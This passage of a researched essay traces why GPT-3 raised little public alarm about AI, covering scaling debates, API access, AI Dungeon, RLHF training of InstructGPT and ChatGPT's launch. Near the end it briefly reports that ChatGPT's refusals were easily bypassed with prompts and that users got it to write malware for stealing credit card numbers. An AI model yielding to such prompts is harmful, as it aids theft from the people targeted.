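| Chance that such AI exists | Irpan's date in 2015 | Irpan's date in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
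| 10% | 2045 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

His 50% date was 35 years away in 2015 and 25 years away in 2020, but half of that change came from five years passing. He moved the early end of the forecast more, by a decade, though he called the exact dates a gut feeling.

GPT-3 was only one of Irpan's reasons. He wrote that he had changed his estimates before people began playing with the model, and that GPT-3 prompted him to explain why. Progress in learning from unlabelled data had surprised him, and he now thought he had underestimated how much research tools would improve. He also raised the share of progress towards human-level AI that he attributed to computing power from 50% to 65%. Among the things other people had done with GPT-3, he was most interested in demonstrations of it writing code, such as Sharif Shameem's. He thought the demonstrations could make programmers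 much more productive if they became five times better.

He sounded more curious than frightened. He pointed out that GPT-3 had no intentions of its own and guessed that adding them would be very difficult. Expecting human-level AI sooner is only alarming if you also expect it to be dangerous, so a shorter timeline is weak evidence of fear.

After GPT-3, one LessWrong commenter gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, rather than within 40. Another felt a surge of panic, then decided it was mostly unwarranted because GPT-3 was about as good as he should have expected after GPT-2. Someone else replied that GPT-3's Harry Potter parodies in different styles had changed their mind the most, because writing them seemed to require some kind of reasoning.

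### The case for being unimpressed

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically and built a Tumblr bot with it, read the GPT-3 paper in the same week as Branwen but found it dull. GPT-2 had shown that making a model bigger could produce surprising results. In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), nostalgebraist argued that everyone knew this by 2020, so GPT-3 was only a larger GPT-2.

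nostalgebraist also questioned whether GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it did better with one example than with none, but further examples helped little. For arithmetic, OpenAI gave it 50 correct sums before asking for an answer. Someone who can add does not need 50 examples to recognise addition, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could show that the first 49 had not. If the model already knew arithmetic from its training, nostalgebraist argued, the experiment revealed little about learning. If it could work out unfamiliar systems of rules, that would be astonishing, and OpenAI should have tested it directly. The experiment with invented words came closer to such a test, and nostalgebraist thought it remarkable, but OpenAI had tried only six words.

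The two writers disagreed more about whether the test scores mattered than about the scores themselves. Branwen also thought standard tests missed what was interesting about GPT-3, and suggested researchers find better ones. But he focused on the trend and the samples, while nostalgebraist looked for something new in the paper, so a person could accept both the scaling curve and the criticism of the experiments.

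In a later review, nostalgebraist stood by most of the critique but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable in 2020. The API's release had "blindsided" nostalgebraist, who had assumed that nobody would want to use a model by putting examples in a prompt. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist complained that everyone else seemed either too impressed and scared by scaling or not impressed and scared enough.

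### Did anyone need to use GPT-3 to be worried by it?

The timing of these reactions is a fairly direct test of whether people had to use a capable model before becoming concerned, because OpenAI did not open the API until 11 June.

| Writer | Main evidence | Use of GPT-3 by then |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen | The scaling results and published samples | Almost certainly none in May |
| orthonormal | How GPT-3 compared with GPT-2 | Unclear |
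| Jones | Branwen's newsletter | Probably none when his worry began |
| Irpan | Earlier research, then other people's demonstrations | None when he first changed his forecast |
| nostalgebraist, who was unimpressed | The paper's experiments | None, but long experience with GPT-2 |

The entry for Jones relies on a comment under his post, apparently written by Jones himself, in which the writer says that "AI anxiety" first appeared in his diary on 3 June, with a link to Branwen's newsletter. The API did not open until eight days later, so Jones seems to have become anxious about AI because he read an argument. Branwen had found GPT-3 "scary" after reading a paper and its samples. Some people therefore did not need to use GPT-3 themselves to become worried.

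Using GPT-3 may still have strengthened these opinions. Branwen got access to the API soon afterwards and wrote poems and parodies with it. He urged readers to look at samples because graphs gave a poor sense of the model. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022, he recalled that the paper had met with "much scoffing" at first. Within half a year, samples from the API had been impressing people for months, and researchers were claiming that the result had been obvious all along. The samples evidently changed many people's opinion of what GPT-3 could do, but most of those people did not become frightened. This suggests that even convincing evidence of ability was not enough to frighten people without some reason to think that ability dangerous.

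OpenAI's own researchers had more experience with GPT-3 than anyone, and some of them took both scaling and safety seriously. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, an AI company that emphasises safety, with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. They included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the paper. Amodei has since said that in the wake of GPT-2 and GPT-3 the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them larger would not by itself make them safe. By this account, both models contributed to their departure. It is impossible to tell how much they learned from using GPT-3, because they had run the scaling experiments themselves and some had worked on AI safety for years. They responded by starting a company rather than campaigning publicly about extinction.

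### Why the alarm did not spread

None of these writers claimed that GPT-3 itself could kill anyone. To share their worry, a reader had to believe that the scaling trend would continue, that lower prediction error would eventually lead to human-level ability, and that an AI with that ability might be uncontrollable. LessWrong readers had been discussing the risk of uncontrollable AI for years, and Irpan wrote that he already knew the usual arguments for AI safety. A newspaper reader who had never heard those arguments would have had little reason to worry about a falling error rate.

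Following the argument also required some technical background. The difference between an error of 1.73 and one of 1.24 means nothing to most people, and it concerned a model that did not exist. Anyone could see the real GPT-3 make mistakes, such as the one Marcus and Davis found with cranberry and grape juice. Experts could also understand the extrapolation without warning of danger. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who began warning about AI in 2023, responded to GPT-3's results by joking that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters (2 to the power of 42).

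Some people who found the argument convincing were reluctant to publicise it. Anyone who warned that powerful AI would be cheap to build was also telling companies that they could afford it. One commenter on Jones's post worried about drawing attention to Branwen's account of why OpenAI was ahead, because it was a persuasive case for competing with OpenAI. A LessWrong moderator who chose to promote Jones's post had a similar concern, but decided after talking to others that the added risk was small.

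Secrecy cannot be the main explanation, though, because the posts were public. On 28 July 2020 the technology news site Slashdot republished the opening of Jones's post, including the prediction of projects 100 times larger. A general technology audience could read it, but no wider surge of concern followed.

Even people who already believed in AI risk mostly carried on as before. Jones wrote in his retrospective that he had mistaken his own "massive update" for a typical one, when he was "a substantial outlier". He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even in circles where he would have expected it.

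Concern grew among safety researchers over the next year and a half. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a LessWrong post from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, reports that OpenAI's work had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, to turn towards making GPT-style models safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, told the post's author that a future GPT combined with "a few other things" could lead to AI that threatened humanity's existence.

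## Was it because few people could use GPT-3?

For more than 17 months, nobody outside OpenAI could use GPT-3 directly without the company's approval. This seems to help explain the public's calm, because it kept most people from trying the model and becoming worried. But public concern still did not surge after OpenAI dropped the requirement in November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT. How much the restriction explains depends on which version of the hands-on-experience explanation is meant.

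### How people got access

Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute were among the first users of the private beta. By 22 September, OpenAI had received "tens of thousands of applications" for the API (OpenAI, 2020), and many of the applicants were presumably still waiting for access.

Early users paid nothing, but from 1 October they had to choose a plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap* reported the terms, which Gwern Branwen had posted on Reddit. A free plan offered 100,000 tokens or three months, whichever ran out first, and the next plan cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens. Synced (2020) reported worries that startups would not be able to afford GPT-3. OpenAI told Tech Monitor (2020) that the API was still in a "limited private beta" with no date for a general release.

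| Period | How to get in | Price |
|---|---|---|
| June to September 2020 | Apply and wait for approval | Free |
| October 2020 to November 2021 | Apply and wait for approval | At first, 100,000 free tokens or three months, then $100 a month or more |
| From 18 November 2021 | Sign up, in supported countries | By September 2022, $18 of free credit, then 2 cents per 1,000 tokens for the most powerful model |
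| ChatGPT, from 30 November 2022 | Sign up | Free |

OpenAI admitted that it could not anticipate everything people might do with its technology, so it began with a private beta while it built tools to control the output and studied problems such as bias. It also gave three reasons for keeping the model on its own computers instead of publishing it. Selling access would help pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model anyway, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the API but could not control copies that people had downloaded.

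When OpenAI reviewed other companies' GPT-3 products before launch, it considered how open-ended they were, among other things. It was wary of programs that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt, because they are easy to misuse. So in 2020 OpenAI was discouraging other companies from offering products like ChatGPT, which later made OpenAI famous.

The products it did approve usually had a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes Viable, which summarised customer feedback for companies, and a search tool from Algolia that answered readers' questions from news archives. A manager who read one of Viable's summaries might not have known that a language model had written it. Such products could reach many people without changing what they thought about AI. Fable Studio's "Lucy" came closer to a chatbot because she could hold a conversation,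 but she was a character from a virtual-reality story.

### How many people used it?

OpenAI published several figures about GPT-3's use, but some of them do not count people at all.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | September 2020 | Applications for access to the API |
| Tens of thousands | March 2021 | Developers building on OpenAI's platform |
| More than 300 | March 2021 | Apps that used GPT-3 |
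| 4.5 billion a day | March 2021 | Words that the API generated |
| 1 million | ChatGPT's first five days | People who had tried ChatGPT |
| 57 million | End of December 2022 | ChatGPT users, as estimated by the bank UBS |
| 100 million | January 2023 | Monthly ChatGPT users, as estimated by UBS |

GPT-3's most impressive usage figure, 4.5 billion words a day, is a poor measure of how many people were using the model. Divided among 90,000 developers, it comes to 50,000 words each per day, the length of a short novel, so most of the text must have gone to apps, and some of it to software that processed documents in bulk.

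The closest comparison is between GPT-3's developers and ChatGPT's users. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, then ChatGPT had roughly 1,100 to 5,000 times as many users in January 2023 as GPT-3 had developers in March 2021, nine months after the API opened. Even in its first five days, ChatGPT drew 11 to 50 times as many people as that.

These ratios are rough because the developer count is a running total, while the 100 million are people who used ChatGPT in a single month. UBS also had no access to OpenAI's records. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reports that the bank used web traffic data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which showed about 13 million visitors a day. Wodecki's *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (2023) gives the bank's figure as 123 million monthly visitors. The estimate for the end of December,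 which appears in ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), also came from UBS. But an error of 20 or 30 million would not change the comparison with GPT-3 much.

More importantly, the ratios leave out everyone who used GPT-3 through an app or signed up after March 2021. Visits to OpenAI's website offer another comparison, and one company measured them the same way before and after ChatGPT's launch. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits, 4B Page Views* reports that the number of individual visitors grew nearly tenfold in the first month after ChatGPT's release and nearly doubled again in January, an almost twentyfold increase in all. If about 100 million people visited in January, about 5 million visited in November 2022. Many of them probably came for DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, or to read about the company.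 Still, millions of people were apparently visiting the site before ChatGPT's release, and they could have signed up for GPT-3 there.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon let far more people play with a language model than the API did. In this online game, the player types what a character does or says, and the model writes what happens next. Nick Walton, who later co-founded the company Latitude to develop the game, released the best-known early version in December 2019. It ran on GPT-2 and drew 100,000 players in its first week. Publishers Weekly reported that it had more than a million monthly users by August 2020. TechBuzz's *AI Dungeon Maker Latitude Raises $3.3 Million to Create Endless Gaming* put the number at 1.5 million in February 2021 and called the game one of the only ways for a novice to experience GPT-3. Even if all 1.5 million used GPT-3, ChatGPT had about 67 times as many users two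 years later.

Most AI Dungeon players probably never used the full GPT-3 model. In July 2020 Latitude launched a version of the game called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3 and cost $10 a month. Free players got Griffin, a weaker model that for a time also belonged to the GPT-3 family. Latitude later replaced it with a version of GPT-J, which OpenAI did not make. It's unclear how many players subscribed. If one in 20 of the million players did, Dragon had 50,000 subscribers, about the same as the number of developers using OpenAI's API.

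Dragon was also a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities, as Walton warned on Twitter (nickwalton00, 2020). Latitude had trained the model further on text adventures, and it could use only about the last 1,000 tokens of a story (roughly 750 words). When a player began with a custom prompt, Latitude had GPT-2 write the first reply, so that people could not use the game as a back door to the API. Someone who opened with a hard question to test GPT-3 would therefore get an answer from the older model. After the first reply, Walton said, "basically the entire game runs on GPT-3".

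His warning mattered outside the game, because some of the samples that shaped GPT-3's reputation in the summer of 2020 evidently came from AI Dungeon. One person replied to him that they were seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations made with the game than with the official API.

The players are still useful for testing the personal version of the explanation, because they saw GPT-2 and GPT-3 do the same job within a few months of each other. This kind of improvement had alarmed Branwen when he read the GPT-3 paper. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher and writer, had played as a goose in December 2019. When she tried again in July 2020, she found the game much better at remembering that she had wings and a beak. Walton told Publishers Weekly that players "could tell very clearly when they got switched to GPT-3", and that many had offered to pay for it. He was selling subscriptions, so he had reason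 to stress their enthusiasm. Even so, players who noticed a great improvement and offered to pay for it were not obviously worried about where AI was heading.

AI Dungeon's players revolted over privacy and censorship after Latitude introduced a filter in April 2021 to stop people from generating sexual content involving children. The filter flagged harmless phrases such as "eight-year-old laptop", and players learned that human moderators could read their private stories. Many left angry reviews. They clearly cared about the game and were willing to complain in public, but they complained about how Latitude treated them.

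A weakness of this evidence is that people play AI Dungeon for fun and expect a fantasy story to be strange. A model that writes a good fight with a dragon gives the player little reason to think that it could do her job, let alone that its successors could endanger humanity. AI Dungeon is therefore better evidence of how people reacted to GPT-3 as entertainment than of how they would have reacted if they had used it for their own work.

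### What happened when OpenAI ended the waitlist

The waitlist does not seem to have been the main thing keeping people calm, because concern hardly rose in the year after OpenAI ended it. Pew's measure of concern was only one point higher in December 2022 than in 2021. The newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues analysed, which covered much of the same period, still rarely mentioned threats to humanity's existence.

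OpenAI also sold better versions of GPT-3 that were trained to follow instructions, and it made them the default in January 2022. Sam Altman later said that the model ChatGPT was based on had been in the API for about 10 months before ChatGPT came out. Anyone who signed up in the summer of 2022 could have used something close to ChatGPT. Altman added that OpenAI had kept urging developers to build a chat product, and that nobody quite did. But some developers say that OpenAI's rules prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots for a long time.

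One defence of the access explanation is that ending the waitlist may have changed little. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*, the wait was already short by then, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, had launched a competing model that summer. If most people who wanted GPT-3 could already get it, opening sign-up would have let in only a few more. But that would mean the waitlist had stopped being much of an obstacle even earlier, and concern had not surged then either.

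Price is a weaker reason to think that few people could try GPT-3. OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022) lists $18 of free credit for new users, to be spent within three months. At 2 cents per 1,000 tokens, that bought 900,000 tokens from the most powerful model, or about 675,000 words. The free plan of October 2020 had allowed about 75,000 words. Someone could have found out what GPT-3 could do long before using up the credit. The price may well have stopped people from using GPT-3 every day, though, and it would have been a serious problem for anyone who wanted to offer a free chatbot to millions. Altman said that each conversation with ChatGPT cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing.

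The need for an account doesn't explain much either, since ChatGPT required one too. A more plausible explanation is that OpenAI described the API as a tool for developers, so most other people would have assumed it was not for them. Using it did not require writing code, because OpenAI's website had a page called the Playground where users could type a prompt and read what the model wrote. OpenAI said in 2021 that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, and that some had never programmed before. But people had to find the Playground and know what to type into it.

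Lack of publicity is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI did not plan a bigger publicity campaign for ChatGPT than for GPT-3. It called ChatGPT's release a "low-key research preview", and an account quoted by Willison (2023) says that many employees who were not directly involved did not notice it. Some of those who did notice bet on how many users it would have in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Users publicized it themselves by posting their conversations.

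Twitter users had done the same for GPT-3 in July 2020, but most people who saw those posts and wanted to try the model had to apply and wait. By the time they could simply sign up, 16 months later, GPT-3 was old news. In December 2022, anybody who saw a friend's conversation with ChatGPT could start their own within minutes and post it. GPT-3 never had wide attention and easy access at the same time. The quiet year after sign-up opened shows that easy access was not enough to start a craze, but a craze may still have required it.

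### Would a small group have been excited by ChatGPT?

*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn 2023) reports that OpenAI let a small group of beta testers try ChatGPT before its release, but they did not take to it as the company had hoped. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said people weren't sure what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for particular professions for a while, ran into difficulties, and then released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement that followed.

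If OpenAI changed little between testing and release, the testers and the public used much the same product, and their reactions probably differed because there were far more public users. Among a million users, a few will think of asking for a *Seinfeld* script or help with a bug in their code, and everyone else sees the results and gets ideas of what to try. A small group of testers has far fewer such ideas to share. The testers may also have already known GPT-3 and been harder to surprise, and a lukewarm reception doesn't show a lack of fear. Even so, the episode makes it more plausible that a private beta of GPT-3 would have drawn little attention whatever the model could do.

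UBS called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer internet app its analysts could recall, but AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had spread considerably faster. Millions of people took up Pokémon GO without coming to fear for humanity. A product's popularity can spread worry only if something about the product, or about what people are saying at the time, gives its users a reason to worry.

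### How much does limited access explain?

For the mass-use version, limited access explains a great deal, because OpenAI's approval process made a mass audience impossible for the first 17 months. The year of open sign-up that followed shows that "access" has to include more than permission: people also need a free product that they recognise as meant for them, and a reason to try it while their friends are talking about it. Defined that broadly, access may account for most of the difference between 2020 and 2023, but it also overlaps with other differences, such as whether the model behaved like an assistant.

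A product can also be in mass use without most people using it. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) notes that by May 2023 most Americans had heard of ChatGPT but few had used it. Personal experience alone therefore can't easily explain the public's growing concern. If a fifth of American adults had tried a chatbot by the summer of 2023, 70% of those users (0.14 / 0.20) would have had to switch to being more concerned than excited to produce the whole 14-point rise in Pew's figures. Many of the people who became worried must have learned about chatbots from someone else.

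Limited access is a much weaker defense of the personal version, which is about the people who did get in. Without a survey of GPT-3's developers or Dragon's subscribers, the only evidence is what some of them wrote and did. Mostly, they built products, played games and posted funny samples. A defender of the personal version can still say that GPT-3 was not capable enough, or that its users could not easily see what it was capable of, but both replies attribute the lack of concern to the model rather than the waitlist.

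Limited access is least convincing as an explanation for why influential people weren't more concerned. Researchers, executives and technology journalists had a better chance of getting access than most people, and those without it could ask a colleague to run a few prompts, as Gary Marcus did. Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 for its own products by September 2020. From November 2021, any professor or columnist in a supported country could sign up without joining a waitlist. Some presumably didn't bother until ChatGPT became popular, and its popularity may have mattered because it got them to try a language model. But many influential people had seen GPT-3 at first hand by then, and the waitlist cannot explain why so few of them warned about AI risk.

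## Was it because GPT-3 did not behave like an assistant?

The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, so people who typed in a question or request often got something other than an answer. OpenAI later addressed this with assistant-style fine-tuning, which uses human examples and ratings to make a model do what users ask. If people become concerned about AI by using it themselves, the lack of tuning could explain the absence of a surge better than the waitlist does, because even people who used GPT-3 may not have seen what it could do. But OpenAI began offering tuned models to developers in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and concern did not surge then either.

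### How GPT-3 handled a request

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's blog post announcing InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, shows how both models responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 wrote four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began, "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they had sent the pictures back to Earth for everyone to see.

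Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained the first result in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3 was guessing what would come next if the prompt were text on a random web page. A line like this one might well come from a list of exercises for teachers, where the next line would be another exercise. The list is therefore a sensible guess, but it is useless to a parent who wants the moon landing explained.

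OpenAI chose this example to promote its newer model, and because GPT-3 draws its words at random, a second attempt might have produced an explanation. But the problem was common enough that Fortune (2022) reported it could be "very difficult" to get GPT-3 to write what a user wanted. OpenAI's documentation for davinci-002, a later replacement for the GPT-3 base models, warns that such models "are not trained with instruction following" and directs most customers to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

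Tuned models, by contrast, tend to respond to an unfinished sentence as if it were a question. In an example from RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the prompt is "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The tuned model Tülu 3 writes a complete sentence about George W. Bush and then gives the dates of his two terms, rather than just supplying the name.

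### What people had to do to get an answer

In 2020, a person who wanted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing could describe a teacher talking to a class of six-year-olds, stop just as the teacher begins to speak, and let GPT-3 continue. Or she could write two or three questions with good answers and put her own question at the end. Users seem to have learned these techniques quickly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people did not often submit plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had to pay contractors to write some before it could train its first tuned models.

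Users also had to choose settings, above all the "temperature", T, which controls how often the program picks a less likely word. The program raises every word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" had a probability of 0.41 and "floor" 0.19, so "mat" was about 2.2 times as likely. At a temperature of 0.5, "mat" would be about 4.7 times as likely, and at 0 the program would always choose it. A low temperature suits computer code, where most unlikely words are mistakes, and a higher one suits jokes and stories.

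Even with a good prompt and suitable settings, users had to throw away much of the output. Max Woolf, who had written software for generating text with GPT-2, tried the GPT-3 beta and described it on his blog, minimaxir (2020). He had GPT-3 imitate his tweets and judged 30–40% of the results "usable comedically", compared with 5–10% for GPT-2. At the midpoints of those ranges, a user would need about three attempts for each good tweet with GPT-3 and about 13 with GPT-2. Woolf thought this was a massive improvement, but that the failure rate was still far too high for a commercial product, especially since each attempt could be slow. He also noted that people who posted demonstrations often hid the prompt, so their audience could not see how much work had gone into it.

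Woolf had more practice with such models than almost any newcomer, and he had just watched the success rate rise about fivefold. He still concluded that GPT-3 would not replace software engineers soon "or become Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He is only one user, but he knew how to get good results from GPT-3 and was not alarmed by it.

### How OpenAI trained a model to answer

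Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors.

In the first step, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on these examples. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some from contractors and some from API users. The training was still next-word prediction, but every request in the dataset was followed by a good response, so the model learned to predict a response after a request.

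In the second step, the contractors ranked answers that models had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts they put between four and nine answers in order. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. OpenAI used these to train a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. For each pair, the training procedure calculates this error, or loss:

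loss = −log σ(r(prompt, preferred answer) − r(prompt, other answer)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the contractor preferred the first answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, the same kind of measure that OpenAI used for next-word prediction. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. The model could not predict every choice correctly, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

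The third step was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The model from the first step wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure made high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had it maximise the score minus a penalty:

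r(prompt, answer) − β × log(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer))

P_old is the probability the first-step model gives the answer, P_new is the probability the model in training gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model loses points for answers it has made much more likely than they were under the first-step model. This training also lowered the model's results on some standard tests, so the researchers mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, which reversed most of the decline.

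### What the tuning changed

To test the result, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors compare answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. When asked to summarise a supplied text or answer questions about it, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3.

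The small model could win without knowing more than the large one, because contractors judged how well an answer did what the user wanted. A small model that attempts the task can beat a large one that responds by writing more tasks. OpenAI suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. The tuning took less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, so it could not have taught the model much new.

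A better prompt could bring out some of these abilities without any tuning. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the best introduction in front of each prompt, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 71% of the time, down from 85%. By the reward model's formula, this reduced the score gap from 1.73 to 0.90, so an hour's work by an expert closed about half of it.

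All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff, and the judges were contractors rating answers to other people's prompts. But two of the checks are reassuring. Contractors who had not helped to train the model preferred it about as strongly as those who had, and the result hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, even though those prompts should have favoured GPT-3.

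Many people who tried GPT-3 in 2020 probably underestimated it, especially those who typed in a few plain questions and gave up. But this can't explain why most enthusiasts stayed calm, because they knew how to write prompts and posted many of the results on Twitter.

### The tuning, the chat window and the price

ChatGPT combined three changes that OpenAI could have made separately. OpenAI had tuned the model, and it added a chat window and let people use the model for free. People often explain ChatGPT's success by saying that it was a chatbot, which doesn't distinguish between these changes.

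In a chat window, a user who gets an answer that is too long or misses the point can say so in a few words. The model retains nothing from one reply to the next, so the program sends it the earlier messages along with each new one, and the model continues the whole transcript. On GPT-3's API, a user who got a bad result normally went back and rewrote the prompt.

GPT-3's users could imitate a chat by writing the opening of a dialogue between a human and an AI. In Sequoia's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*, Altman recalls that people loved to talk to GPT-3 in the Playground, although it was "terrible at chat". He was speaking years later, after chat had proved successful. The data behind InstructGPT suggest a smaller role for chat, since contractors classed only 8.4% of customers' prompts as chat and 45.6% as requests to generate text.

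The changes did not all come at once, which makes it possible to compare the stages:

| Product | Tuned to follow instructions | Chat window | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | No | No | Approved applicants |
| Early InstructGPT models, January 2021 | Yes | No | Approved applicants |
| InstructGPT as the API's default, January 2022 | Yes | No | Anyone in a supported country, for a fee |
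| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes, including on conversations | Yes | The public, free of charge |

There was no surge of concern in January 2022, when OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, its default model. The press covered the change as a safety improvement. Axios described InstructGPT as better at following instructions and slightly less toxic, and the danger Leike raised in that article was disinformation. Fortune wrote that OpenAI had an "alignment problem", meaning that GPT-3 did not write what its users wanted. AI safety researchers associate the word "alignment" with the survival of humanity, but readers were hearing about it as a matter of product quality.

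The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the chat window and free access arrived on the same day, and OpenAI had also changed the training. Contractors wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. In the one comparison OpenAI published, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT answered as if this had happened and wrote that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the modern country. A user who saw only the first answer could reasonably conclude that the machine had no idea what it was talking about, much as Marcus and Davis had concluded about GPT-3.

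### What ChatGPT's makers said

Several of the people who built ChatGPT have said that it was not a great technical advance. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Leike said that ChatGPT was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that its scores on standard tests did not differ much from those of earlier models, "but ChatGPT is more accessible and usable".

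Leike was comparing ChatGPT with models that had been on the API "for almost a year", which means the models of 2022. Liam Fedus, who also helped build ChatGPT, said OpenAI had tuned it from the same language model as InstructGPT. These statements therefore don't show that the GPT-3 of 2020 was already as good as ChatGPT and that only the packaging changed, although Heaven encourages that reading when he describes ChatGPT as "a more polished version of a two-year-old technology".

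The name InstructGPT is also confusing. In their paper, Ouyang and colleagues started from the 2020 version of GPT-3, whereas Heaven describes InstructGPT as a tuned GPT-3.5. Both may be right, because OpenAI said the InstructGPT models on its API were updated versions of the ones in the paper.

Between the GPT-3 of 2020 and ChatGPT, OpenAI tuned the model to follow instructions, replaced the base model with GPT-3.5, and added conversational training and a chat window. Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of instruction tuning alone by comparing tuned and untuned versions of the same GPT-3. Leike and Schulman were talking about the conversational training and the chat window. Neither comparison includes the move to GPT-3.5, so they don't show how much of the difference between 2020 and late 2022 was due to a more capable model.

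OpenAI also had reasons to play down what was new in ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, said the team had not seen it as "a completely new risk" because GPT-3.5 was already available. That was part of the company's case for releasing it without unusual precautions. Test scores would not measure how surprising these models can be to outsiders, and Agarwal admitted that people who work on them every day forget this.

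On why ChatGPT became so popular, Leike said, "We don't know." Its builders also remember the early signs differently. Fedus said the private beta had given them confidence that people might enjoy the product, and Schulman remembered positive impressions, but Greg Brockman recalled testers who weren't sure what to talk to it about. Fedus singled out the conversational data, which he said had a big positive effect on the model. If he is right, OpenAI had improved the model itself by training it to converse, as well as giving it a chat window.

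### Would a polite assistant frighten people or reassure them?

Assistant-style training made language models easier to use, but there are good arguments both that this would frighten people and that it would reassure them.

A model tuned to act as an assistant makes a much stronger first impression. Someone who asks GPT-3 about the moon landing and gets a list of exercises will probably think the program is stupid. If she asks ChatGPT about a problem from her own work and immediately gets a competent answer, she may start to wonder what the next version will be able to do. She also can't dismiss the answer as cherry-picked, because she chose the question and saw the first reply.

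Conversation also encourages people to imagine someone on the other side. According to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, an essay written three years after the launch, the prompt changed from a "piece of writing for the model to finish" to a question that called for an answer, though the underlying process stayed the same. Months before ChatGPT's release, a Google employee became convinced that LaMDA, the company's internal chatbot, was sentient after talking with it. His case is extreme, and believing that a machine has feelings is different from fearing it. Still, it is hard to worry that an AI will turn against people without first thinking of it as something that could want to harm them.

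A tuned assistant can also seem to disobey. People knew the original GPT-3 as a text generator, so when it produced something vile, they blamed its training data or OpenAI's filters. ChatGPT refused many requests, but Agarwal said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got around the refusals. Users soon had it producing malware for stealing credit card numbers. A program that says it is not allowed to do something and then does it looks more like a machine out of control, even if its text is no worse than GPT-3's. OpenAI had warned that following instructions might make its models easier to misuse, because they would follow harmful ones too.

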